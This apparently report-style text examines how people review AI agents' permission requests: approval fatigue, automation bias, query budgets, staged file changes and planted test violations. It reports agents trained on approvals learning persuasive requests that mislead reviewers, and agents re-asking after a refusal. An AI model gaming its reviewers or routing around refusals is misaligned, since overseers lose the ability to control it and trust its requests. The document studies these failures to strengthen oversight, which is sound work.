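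Anthropic also published figures from ordinary use. Users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, but they reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent submits for approval. Many users have stopped answering some or all of the prompts:

- As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt.
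- Five percent allow every shell command, and another 43 percent allow general-purpose interpreters such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can.
- Sixty-two percent have either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.
- A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

The 5 and 43 percent appear to be shares of all active users. If so, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

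A 97 percent approval rate doesn't by itself show fatigue, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97 percent of commands if the other 3 percent were unacceptable. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that users engage more with plans than with single commands. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the 39 percent figure doesn't measure how many violations they notice. Users who bypass prompts may also still be watching the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often.

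The experiment is stronger evidence because the right answer was known, but it has several limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify a new default. The testers were working outside their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about, and they might have read more carefully if it had. Each tester saw only one dangerous command. This kept violations realistically rare, but it means the experiment can't measure how consistent any one person is. The post also doesn't say whether the vendor randomized the command's position. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were the fastest clickers, part of the fall from 17 to 5 percent reflects differences between testers rather than the number of prompts they had answered.

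### How much volume explains

Even early in a session, about 83 percent of testers approved the dangerous command. Had that rate held throughout, about 179 testers would have refused it instead of 143, and about 874 would still have approved it. Preventing the decline within sessions would therefore have prevented only a small share of the approvals. The measured refusal rates are also far below Turan's curve, which starts at 100 percent and never falls below 20.

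Professional testers have probably clicked through many prompts at work, so some may have arrived already habituated. That earlier habituation, rather than the queries in the session, could explain some of the early misses. The rarity of dangerous commands could also explain some, because nothing had led the testers to expect one.

Reviewers also perform poorly when violations are common and there are few queries. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested 80 volunteers on 12 decisions each, half of them about violations. The volunteers worked in four groups of 20, each with a different type of prompt.

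| What the prompt showed | Violations approved | Acceptable actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact command details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers who saw only a short description approved more than half the violations, although they had little chance to tire and violations were as common as acceptable actions. Many of these violations depended on earlier steps, such as sending an approved recipient a file that the agent had built from restricted data. Even an attentive reviewer can't judge such a request without seeing those steps. Reorganizing the log may have helped as well, but the 95 percent interval for its effect runs from 19.7 points fewer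 violations approved to 3.8 points more.

Better prompts also take the reviewer more time. At the median times in the table, sixty queries would take about 16 minutes with the short description and 33 minutes with the consequence statement. A developer who improves each prompt without sending fewer of them adds to the reviewer's workload. The experiment was too short to test how this would affect the reviewer over a working day.

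### Incident reports and hospital alerts

User review can also fail when people use agents on their own files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026 and mostly from GitHub issue trackers. The reports include confirmed harm, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 reports (36 percent). In 80 of these, users had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action, and some reports fall into both groups. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

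Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals to the hundreds of prompts users would otherwise face in a session. These users answer no queries at all, so their approval fatigue goes further than careless clicking. The 290 reports don't establish how common this is, because people post about disasters more often than about deletions they stopped in time, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. Failures of the model contributed to 168 reports and failures of the surrounding software to 218, so better review alone would not have prevented most of them.

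Medicine has a longer record. Hospital software warns clinicians about drug interactions and reminds them of recommended care, and clinicians can override these alerts. Overriding a drug warning is like approving an agent's query, because the action goes ahead in both cases. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite estimates that clinicians override between 49 and 96 percent of alerts. Many of those overrides are justified, as are many approvals.

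Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts: overload from too much information, and a gradual loss of response to familiar alerts. They used data on about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, so three additional reminders would leave acceptance at about a third of its original rate. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for each rise of 5 percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

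The number of patients or visits made no detectable difference, so workload alone doesn't explain the result. Clinicians' responses to six new reminders also didn't decline over the following months, although Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to a research-recruitment alert fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. The data best fit the idea that people respond less when many alerts arrive together and few are informative. They don't prove it, because clinicians who received more reminders may also have received less useful ones. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which a simple account based on total volume doesn't explain.

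Newer hospital research suggests that the timing of alerts matters as well as their number. In interviews reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for some other purpose. Users may also dismiss an agent's questions quickly if they interrupt unrelated work.

### Query budgets

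The most obvious remedy is to limit how many queries the agent may send in a day, but its value depends on which queries the agent still sends. Suppose the office agent has 60 doubtful actions, 6 of them violations, and a reviewer who follows Turan's curve with a capacity of 25. If the agent sends all 60 and the violations fall evenly among them, the reviewer's average reliability is 0.79, so the reviewer catches about 4.7 violations. If the agent sends only the 25 it ranks as riskiest and these include 5 of the 6 violations, the reviewer catches all 5. If the ranking is no better than chance, the 25 queries include only 2.5 violations on average, so the reviewer catches fewer than without the limit. The limit helps only if the top 25 contain more than 79 percent of the violations.

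The developer also has to decide what the agent does with the other 35 actions. If the agent carries them out, any violation among them goes through without a query. If it holds them until the next day, nothing goes through, but the work is delayed and a backlog may form. A budget is therefore safer when the agent waits if a question goes unanswered.

Even a good budget would achieve little if reviewers performed like Anthropic's testers. At a catch rate of 17 percent, they would stop, on average, fewer than one of the 5 violations in the 25 queries.

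*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also found that people didn't scrutinize actions more when they received fewer queries. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned tasks. One group answered a query about every action. For a second group, a language model cleared 8 harmless actions and referred the rest to the participants. A third group first wrote rules to allow, ask about or forbid four kinds of action, such as spending money.

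| Arrangement | Queries per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query for every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model clears some actions first | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Participant's own rules first | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The second group had fewer queries, and 7 in 10 concerned overreach, compared with 7 in 18 for the first group, but the second group approved no less of the overreach. The third group's approval rate isn't directly comparable, because people who had forbidden a kind of action never received queries about it, so only the more permissive participants answered those queries. Some approvals may have been sensible, since most people in every group were happy for the agent to call the airport and confirm a flight. A session with 18 queries is probably too short to cause much fatigue, so the experiment provides little evidence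 about the effect of cutting a hundred queries to twenty.

### Thresholds that respond to load

A developer can also make the threshold for asking depend on how many queries the reviewer has already answered. On the sloping part of Turan's curve, each extra query lowers the reviewer's reliability by 0.02 on each of the m queries still to come. If those queries have an average violation risk of p̄, the extra query lets through 0.02 · m · p̄ more violations on average. Adding this to the earlier cost rule gives

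p > (c_ask / c_wrong + 0.02 · m · p̄) / r

With a query loss of 1, a violation loss of 20, a reviewer reliability of 0.8 and no further queries expected, the agent should ask when the risk is above about 6 percent. If it expects 20 more queries with an average risk of 10 percent, the threshold rises to about 11 percent, because the agent saves the reviewer's attention for those riskier queries.

Applying the rule requires a forecast of the day's queries and a measured fatigue curve. The agent would also need to know about other demands on the reviewer, who may be answering prompts from several programs. As the threshold rises, the agent may carry out an action in the afternoon that it would have asked about in the morning. For harmful or permanent actions, the developer can avoid this by having the agent postpone the action when the reviewer is overloaded.

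Many current recommendations base the threshold on stakes, which are easier to assess than fatigue. In the Singapore Consensus report on AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe oversight at defined points that depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They note that Microsoft has argued for referring only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. Hospitals have tried similar tiers of alerts, but the 2026 review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites only single-site feasibility studies of them.

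### Reviewing plans and batches

Plan-level review replaces many small queries with one larger one. Before starting work, the office agent could submit a list of the folders it intends to delete, with the owner of each, and proceed without further queries about them if the user approves. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* names ACE and Devin as systems that use plan approval. The 39 percent rejection rate in Claude Code is a reason to expect users to engage more with plans. Users also see a plan before the agent has done any harm or spent hours on the wrong approach.

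A plan can be vague, however, and the agent may depart from it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do. If a user approves a plan to "remove unused media", the agent may later decide that a colleague's photographs are unused. Approval should therefore cover only the files and actions that the plan lists, and the agent should send a new query before doing anything else. This brings back some of the queries, especially in exploratory work, where the agent can't know in advance which files it will need.

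In batch review, the agent finishes a unit of work and then shows the user all the changes together. This interrupts the user less often and lets them compare related actions at a convenient time. Rejections may also become less unusual, because if 2 percent of actions are violations, a batch of 20 contains at least one about a third of the time. But the user still has to find that violation among 19 acceptable changes. A batch of 200 changes with a single approve button would mean fewer queries but make careful review less likely.

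### Reversible actions that need no query

Batch review after the fact is safe only if the user can still undo the changes. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that stages every change an agent makes, so the original files stay intact until the user commits the session. The agent can edit or delete files in the project folder without permission. YoloFS still asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo the disclosure of a password.

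On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user interactions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. Copilot needed 1.3 and Gemini 2.2, while Codex, which runs commands in a restricted environment first, also needed 0.4. These counts leave out the final review, and the tasks were single operations, so the saving may differ in a long session.

Zhong and colleagues also designed 11 tasks in which an ordinary command had hidden destructive effects. After seeing a list of the changed files, the agent reversed the damage itself in 8 of them. In the other 3, which included a deployment script that deleted the source files, it considered the changes normal and left them for the user to accept or reject. An automated program stood in for the user throughout, so the test shows that a person could have rejected those changes, but not that a person would have noticed them.

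Staging is probably the most reliable way to reduce queries, because it works even if the reviewer isn't paying attention when the agent acts. It only covers effects that stay inside the system, so it can hold a deletion for a week until someone reviews it, but not an email to a client. It also takes storage, and colleagues may start to rely on staged changes before anyone has approved them.

### Limits on repeated queries

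Repeated questions are good ones to cut because they tire the reviewer and add little information. In the study by Ancker and colleagues, about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders and a third of the drug alerts repeated an earlier one for the same patient within a year. An agent can avoid repeats by remembering the answer. If the user has approved deleting temporary files in one folder, the agent needn't ask again about the same kind of file in that folder that afternoon.

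Remembered answers are dangerous when they cover too much. The rules that Claude Code users wrote for themselves were often broad enough to allow any command, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security* warns that "always allow" options silently widen what the agent may do. Inferring a standing permission from past behavior is riskier still. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish, so a system shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. Otherwise the agent would turn a tired user's clicks into a rule and stop asking. Remembered answers should be narrow and expire, and they should never cover permanent or sensitive actions.

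Repeat requests after a refusal should also be limited. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way forward after a user denies a request, which can lead to several queries about much the same action. If a reviewer sees three queries and has an independent 80 percent chance of stopping a violation on each, the chance of stopping it all three times is only 51 percent. The agent should treat a refusal as ruling out the outcome, so that a user who has refused to let it delete the photographs doesn't later have to refuse to let it overwrite them.

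### Keeping reviewers alert to rare violations

One way to make violations seem less rare is to plant queries whose right answer is known to be "no". Mitchell and colleagues propose planted errors as a test of reviewers, with a break, a change of task or retraining for those who miss them. They also suggest having reviewers work in shifts and tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes. Their position paper doesn't test these measures on people who supervise agents.

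The search experiments give only modest support. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback on each answer, and it also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve detection over having two people read each image.

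Planted queries also add to the load on an agent's reviewer, which they are meant to offset. If one query in twenty is planted, a user with 60 real queries a day would get about 3 more. That is a small addition for an estimate of how many violations the user catches, but the estimate takes time to become useful. In one day, a reviewer who catches only 13.6 percent of violations would miss all 3 plants about two-thirds of the time, and a reviewer who catches 30 percent would miss them all about a third of the time. Over 20 working days, 60 planted queries would distinguish the two fairly well, because the first reviewer would be expected to catch about 8 and the second about 18.

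## Reviewers who accept what the agent proposes

Sending fewer queries achieves little if the reviewer approves the first one without checking it properly. Only about 17 percent of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command early in a session, before many queries could have tired them. One possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's proposal, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself.

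The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer accepts a wrong proposal, as when the office agent asks to delete the folder of photographs and the user agrees because the agent suggested it. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem that the machine didn't flag. The agent might, for example, list ten folders for deletion and mark two as doubtful. The user checks only those two and misses the photographs, which are in one of the other eight.

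Researchers can measure errors of commission by having people judge a case before and after they see the machine's answer, then counting how many correct first judgments they abandon for a wrong suggestion. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, takes this measure from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. If 40 users would refuse the deletion on their own, and 10 of them approve it once the agent proposes it, the proposal has caused 10 wrong approvals.

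### Other reasons for the same approval

Suppose the office agent asks to delete a 14-gigabyte folder that nobody has opened for two years. The user approves, and a colleague loses her photographs. We can't tell from the approval alone what went wrong.

| Explanation | What happened | What might have changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of information | The query didn't name the folder's owner | Naming the owner |
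| Approval fatigue | The query named the owner, but it was the sixtieth that day and the user didn't read it | Sending fewer queries |
| Justified trust | The agent had been right about hundreds of similar folders, and a backup should have existed | Nothing that was worth the effort |
| Automation bias | The user was rested and saw the owner's name, but assumed the agent had checked with her | Asking what to do with the folder, without proposing to delete it |

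Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, summarizes a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people skip their own checks more often when they have a lot else to think about. Fatigue can therefore make automation bias worse, though the bias also appears in rested reviewers. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less.

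Trust is justified when checking would take more effort than the expected harm is worth, but an agent's track record can make that harm look smaller than it is. In the earlier example with 200 actions a week, 1 in 100 actions was a violation, but so was 1 in 11 of the actions the agent asked about. A deferral rule picks out the doubtful cases, so a user who trusts the agent because its routine work goes well will trust its queries too much.

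### Accepting what one can't see

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI tries to pick it. The AI sees all 24 pieces but not the finished pattern, and the person sees the pattern but not the AI's board. In the main experiment, 210 people read records of such exchanges and took the person's role. They could accept each placement, undo it, ask the AI to explain or check, or give a clearer instruction. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36 percent of the time.

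Each participant saw one of five versions of the same placements.

| What participants saw | Wrong placements accepted | Right placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| Also a precise description of the piece | 57.1% | 78.6% |
| Description, with doubt stated on some wrong placements | 36.4% | 73.7% |
| Description, with doubt stated when the AI's own estimate was uncertain | 50.2% | 60.1% |
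| Original message and the AI's board | 30.1% | 64.8% |

Participants accepted right and wrong placements equally often when they saw the original messages, which were often vague or only repeated the instruction. Lack of information explains much of this, since showing participants the board cut their acceptance of wrong placements by 48 percentage points. But participants who couldn't see the piece could have asked the AI to check, and they usually accepted the placement instead. Automation bias is a more likely explanation for the 30 percent of wrong placements that participants accepted when they could see the board, although some may have misread the pieces.

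The drop from 78 to 36 percent shows the effect that well-targeted statements of doubt can have, but no working system could target them this way, because the researchers knew which placements were wrong and added a statement of doubt to about half of them. Participants also judged recordings, so their decisions did not affect a real puzzle.

### When objecting takes more work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates automation bias with a 2,784-person experiment from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). Participants looked at tables from company reports and judged whether an AI had extracted the right greenhouse gas figure. The researchers had written the AI's answers, so they controlled where the errors were. Each person judged ten answers, and the analysis used the last seven, four of which were wrong.

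Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked an answer as wrong. They objected less often and missed more errors than those who only had to mark the answer. They also raised fewer mistaken objections, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68 percent compared with 66), though this difference disappeared in a regression analysis. The extra work made people more reluctant to object without making them less accurate overall. That reluctance is more harmful in an approval system, where allowing a violation usually does more damage than refusing an acceptable action. A prompt where users can approve with one click but must give a reason to refuse would encourage the same reluctance.

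Showing participants three wrong answers at the start did not clearly make them more careful afterwards, and a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth did not clearly improve accuracy. Participants who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. However, the researchers had measured these attitudes, a week earlier, for only a little under half the sample, and the two groups may also differ in other ways. Every participant saw AI answers, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes they would have made on their own.

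### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

A reviewer who does check may show confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes, and look mainly for evidence that the agent is right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with GPT-4, a model from 2023, and told participants that the model's answers were correct most of the time but not always.

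In the first of their two studies, 192 participants answered difficult questions with two possible answers. The model was right on 75 percent of the questions, and participants could discuss each one with it. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, a loss of 1 percentage point where it was right would cancel a gain of 3 points where it was wrong.

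In the second study, participants researched the model's long answers online, and some also received guidance from the model on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. So asking the office agent's user to look into a deletion before approving it may make the user more confident without improving the decision.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed data from an earlier study with more optimistic results, in which people working with a model did better than either people or models alone. This was probably in part because the people knew some answers that the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models learn more. It may last longer for social norms, because a user often knows things about colleagues that aren't in any file the agent can read, such as which photographs matter to whom.

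### Experienced professionals

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), five of the studies that found automation bias used paid online participants with no stake in the task. Experiments with specialists doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of it, or none. An office user reviewing their own files is closer to the specialists, so there is serious reason to doubt that the large effects seen in the online participants would apply to that user.

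Even so, experts also accept wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale with help from what they believed was an AI system. Its suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table shows the share that the radiologists graded correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
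|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because part of it probably comes from right suggestions raising accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated and that the figures don't transfer directly to practice.

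The clearest evidence of omission comes from *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The AI missed 14 cancers, of which the median reader detected 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers also looked at fewer points per second in these cases when they had the AI. Every reader did the unaided round first, so the order of the rounds could have contributed to the difference. The study also deliberately included many AI errors.

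The AI's false alarms didn't mislead these readers. On the 14 cases where the AI marked something harmless, the share they correctly judged normal rose from 21 to 39 percent. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, quotes the researchers advising makers of such tools to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. Less experienced people may not dismiss them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated scans on which an AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm as unremarkable 63 percent of the time without the AI and 23 percent with it, while the figure for very experienced readers stayed at 63 percent.

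These results suggest that an office agent needs to take as much care over what it doesn't ask about as over what it asks. If it asks a user about two of ten folders, the user may reasonably infer that the other eight are safe, when the classifiers may only have agreed on a low score.

### Training an agent on approvals

Reviewers' mistakes can also shape the agent. If developers reward it for each approval, training favors whatever makes approval more likely, so its requests can become more persuasive without its actions becoming more acceptable. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive.

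An agent can exploit the errors that human evaluators make. Okumura cites Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tend to rate answers that match their expectations above more accurate ones, and that training on such ratings may pass the preference on to the model. Recchia and colleagues cite experiments by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI persuaders. Because the persuaders sometimes argued for wrong answers, the judges became less accurate as the persuaders improved.

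The puzzle experiment shows how an approval reward could favor a less informative request. Participants accepted about 79% of placements with the original, vaguer messages, and about 50% when the messages had precise descriptions and well-placed doubts. An agent that earned one point per acceptance would therefore score higher with the vaguer messages, however often it picked the right piece, because participants accepted both right and wrong placements more often with those messages.

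Developers can weaken this incentive by rewarding what people think of the outcome once they know all the facts. Suppose an approval earns 1 point, auditors examine a randomly chosen share *a* of approved actions, and each violation they find costs L points. If the auditors recognize every violation, an approved violation earns on average

1 − aL

If auditors check 5 percent of approvals, the penalty must exceed 20 points for the agent to lose by getting a violation approved. If they recognize only half the violations they check, it must exceed 40 points. Auditors also need evidence from sources other than the agent, because the request that persuaded the reviewer could mislead them too.

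### Judging before seeing the proposal

One safeguard is to have the user decide what to do before learning what the agent proposes. The prompt could show the folder's owner, its last use and whether a backup exists, then ask whether to keep, archive or delete it. The agent would reveal its plan only after the user answered, and a mismatch would lead to a second look.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted radiographs on their own before seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points for students). Making an initial judgment didn't fully protect them from wrong advice. The losses were much smaller than the gaps among the radiologists in the mammography experiment, but the tasks and measures differ too much to attribute this to people judging first. Comparing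 accuracy before and after feedback also can't show how much the initial judgment helped.

As further support, Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which "cognitive forcing", meaning steps that make people think before they accept an AI's advice, reduced overreliance. Having reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer is harder to arrange for agents than for X-rays, because a query already suggests that the agent would take some action. A neutral question with several options hides the agent's preference only if the agent sometimes asks about folders it would keep.

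### Showing the consequence of an action

A query can also show what an action would lead to as well as the command. In the approval experiment with 80 volunteers, such a prompt went along with fewer approved violations, mostly because it gave reviewers more facts. Hossain and colleagues built their prompt on four principles:

- Quote the user's original restriction, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
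- Show the exact tool, file and recipient from a trusted record, and check again if any of them changes after the approval.
- Combine the action and the relevant earlier steps in one statement of the result.
- Link each claim to the events that support it, and show missing evidence as missing.

For the photographs, the prompt would include a quotation of the user's request to free up space, an explanation that the deletion would remove the only copies of a colleague's pictures, and links to the records of who uploaded them and whether a backup exists. The prompt in the experiment described the effect without labeling it a violation, so the reviewer still had to decide whether it was one.

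Reviewers who saw this prompt answered 81.7 percent of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 57.1 percent for those who saw only a short description. The improvement didn't extend to violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these whether they saw the consequence statement or a plain log of the same facts. One sentence may be too short to explain a file that was passed along several times.

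The statement can itself create automation bias, because the reviewer may accept it without opening the evidence. In a separate test, the monitoring program that supplies such statements detected 89.2 percent of violations. For the violations it missed, a reviewer might see a reassuring or incomplete summary. Hossain and colleagues call for an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries to test whether people notice. Until someone runs it, the safety of these prompts depends partly on the monitor.

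Reviewers need independent facts even when they can see the agent's reasoning. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed cases with help from a language model. When the model's answer was misleading, showing them its reasoning didn't reduce the harm. The study's estimates are very imprecise, but the result is plausible because a wrong conclusion can come with a fluent argument.

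### Stating a specific doubt

If the agent states a specific doubt, the reviewer knows what to check. "I couldn't find out whether Maria has another copy" is more useful than "I may be wrong", because the user can ask Maria. However, adding such a doubt to the right queries is difficult, as the fourth row of the puzzle table illustrates.

In that version, the AI attached doubts to placements based on its own uncertainty. Of the 42 placements with a doubt, 69 percent were wrong, compared with about 64 percent of all placements, so the doubts were hardly better than random. Participants accepted 49 percent of the correct placements when a doubt was attached, compared with 87 percent of the same placements when there was none. They accepted 62 percent of the wrong placements that had no doubt attached, up from 56 percent. That small rise may be chance, but we would expect it if people took the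 absence of a warning as reassurance.

The trade-off is worse when most proposals are acceptable. Suppose 50 of 1,000 queries concern violations, and reviewers respond as in the puzzle. Compared with a precise description alone, well-placed doubts would stop about 10 more violations but hold up 47 more acceptable actions, while doubts based on the AI's own estimate would stop about 3 more and hold up 176 more. A developer should therefore test whether the classifier's uncertainty predicts actual violations before showing it to users.

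Warning reviewers with ratings from other models may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomized trial in which 72 physicians assessed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95 percent interval, 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both additions together, so it can't show which one helped. An average from several models will also miss errors that the models share.

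### Planted violations as a test

An organization can measure how often its reviewers catch violations by planting known ones among real queries, though this does little to improve detection. The planted violations must resemble the ones the organization worries about. In the experiment on greenhouse gas figures, participants caught 82 percent of wrong digits and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules they had been given. A company that planted only obvious violations could conclude that its reviewers catch four in five violations when they miss most of the subtle ones.

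A low catch rate may reflect automation bias, or the planted violations may be hard to recognize. To separate the two, a developer can show the same violation to some reviewers as the agent's proposal and to others as a neutral question, then compare how many approve. If 40 percent approve the proposal and 25 percent approve the neutral version, presenting it as a proposal accounts for 15 percentage points. With 60 answers in each form, the 95 percent interval for that difference extends about 17 points either way, so collecting enough answers takes a team of reviewers or several months.

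Some planted violations should appear among the items on a list that the agent hasn't flagged, to test whether reviewers read beyond the flagged ones. The system must block every planted action, whatever the reviewer decides.

### Making reviewers answer for outcomes

Dratsch suggests in an article by the Radiological Society of North America that people rely less on automation when they feel accountable for their own decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists accountability among the factors that appear to affect the size of automation bias. Dratsch's mammography experiment didn't test this, and the bonus in the experiment by Beck and colleagues is only a weak substitute for accountability, because most participants had little chance of winning it and nobody had to explain a mistake.

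People don't always check what an agent does, even when they have something to lose. Many of the coding-agent incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected happened to people who had let an agent run unchecked on their own files. Reviewers also need to be accountable for mistaken refusals. If they answer only for harmful approvals, they can protect themselves by refusing everything, and the people waiting for the work would bear the loss. An organization should also keep a record of exactly what each reviewer saw, because it would be unfair to blame a user for deleting a colleague's photographs if the query never mentioned the colleague.

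### Is the extra deliberation worth it?

These measures take time, and people dislike them. In the approval experiment, reviewers who saw the consequence prompt took about twice as long as those who saw the short description, and they rated their workload at 43 on a 100-point scale, compared with 27. Users who find prompts tiresome may switch them off, as many Claude Code users have done, and so lose the protection.

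The benefit depends on how common and how serious violations are. Suppose 5 of every 100 queries concern violations, and reviewers respond as they did in that experiment. With the longer prompt, they would stop about 1.5 more violations, but they would also block 5.6 more acceptable actions and spend an extra 28 minutes. Using the earlier losses of 20 for a violation and 5 for a wrong refusal, the gain of 31 barely exceeds the loss of 28, without counting the extra time, so the objection is right about ordinary queries. If a violation brought a loss of 200, as permanently destroying someone's photographs might, the gain would be 308 and the longer prompt would clearly be worthwhile.

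So a developer should reserve forced deliberation for permanent or serious actions, which also means users will encounter it less often. Approving and refusing should take equal effort, given what happened when only objections required extra work. Users' dislike of a safeguard is a poor reason on its own to drop it, because they may not be reading the prompts that feel effortless.

### What the EU AI Act requires

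Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. Under paragraph 4(b), they must enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, notes that the Act doesn't explain how providers should do this. It warns that providers may treat the duty as requiring only a notice about the bias and its causes.

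A notice would probably do little. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Those who could consult error-free advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those whose advice contained errors in three of six cases. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because all the physicians had taken it, but the course didn't remove the effect of wrong advice.

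The same legal analysis also warns that providers might try to comply by encouraging overseers to reject too many outputs, which would harm the organizations that use the system and the people its decisions affect. Measured rates of wrong approvals and wrong refusals would be better evidence of compliance than an on-screen warning, though paragraph 4(b) doesn't require providers to measure either rate.

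The duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which include many medical devices. An office agent that tidies a shared drive probably belongs to neither group, in which case its developer would have no duty under Article 14.

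## An automated reviewer placed before the human one

If people approve most of an agent's requests even when they get few of them, a developer may prefer to have a second model answer most requests and send people only the rest. The argument for this is that an automated reviewer doesn't get tired, catches more violations than a typical person, and makes different mistakes from the agent. If it makes the same mistakes, it will tend to approve the actions the agent was wrong to propose.

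Claude Code's auto mode is a working example with published error rates. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presents it as a middle option between approving every action by hand and turning off all checks.

### How auto mode reviews an action

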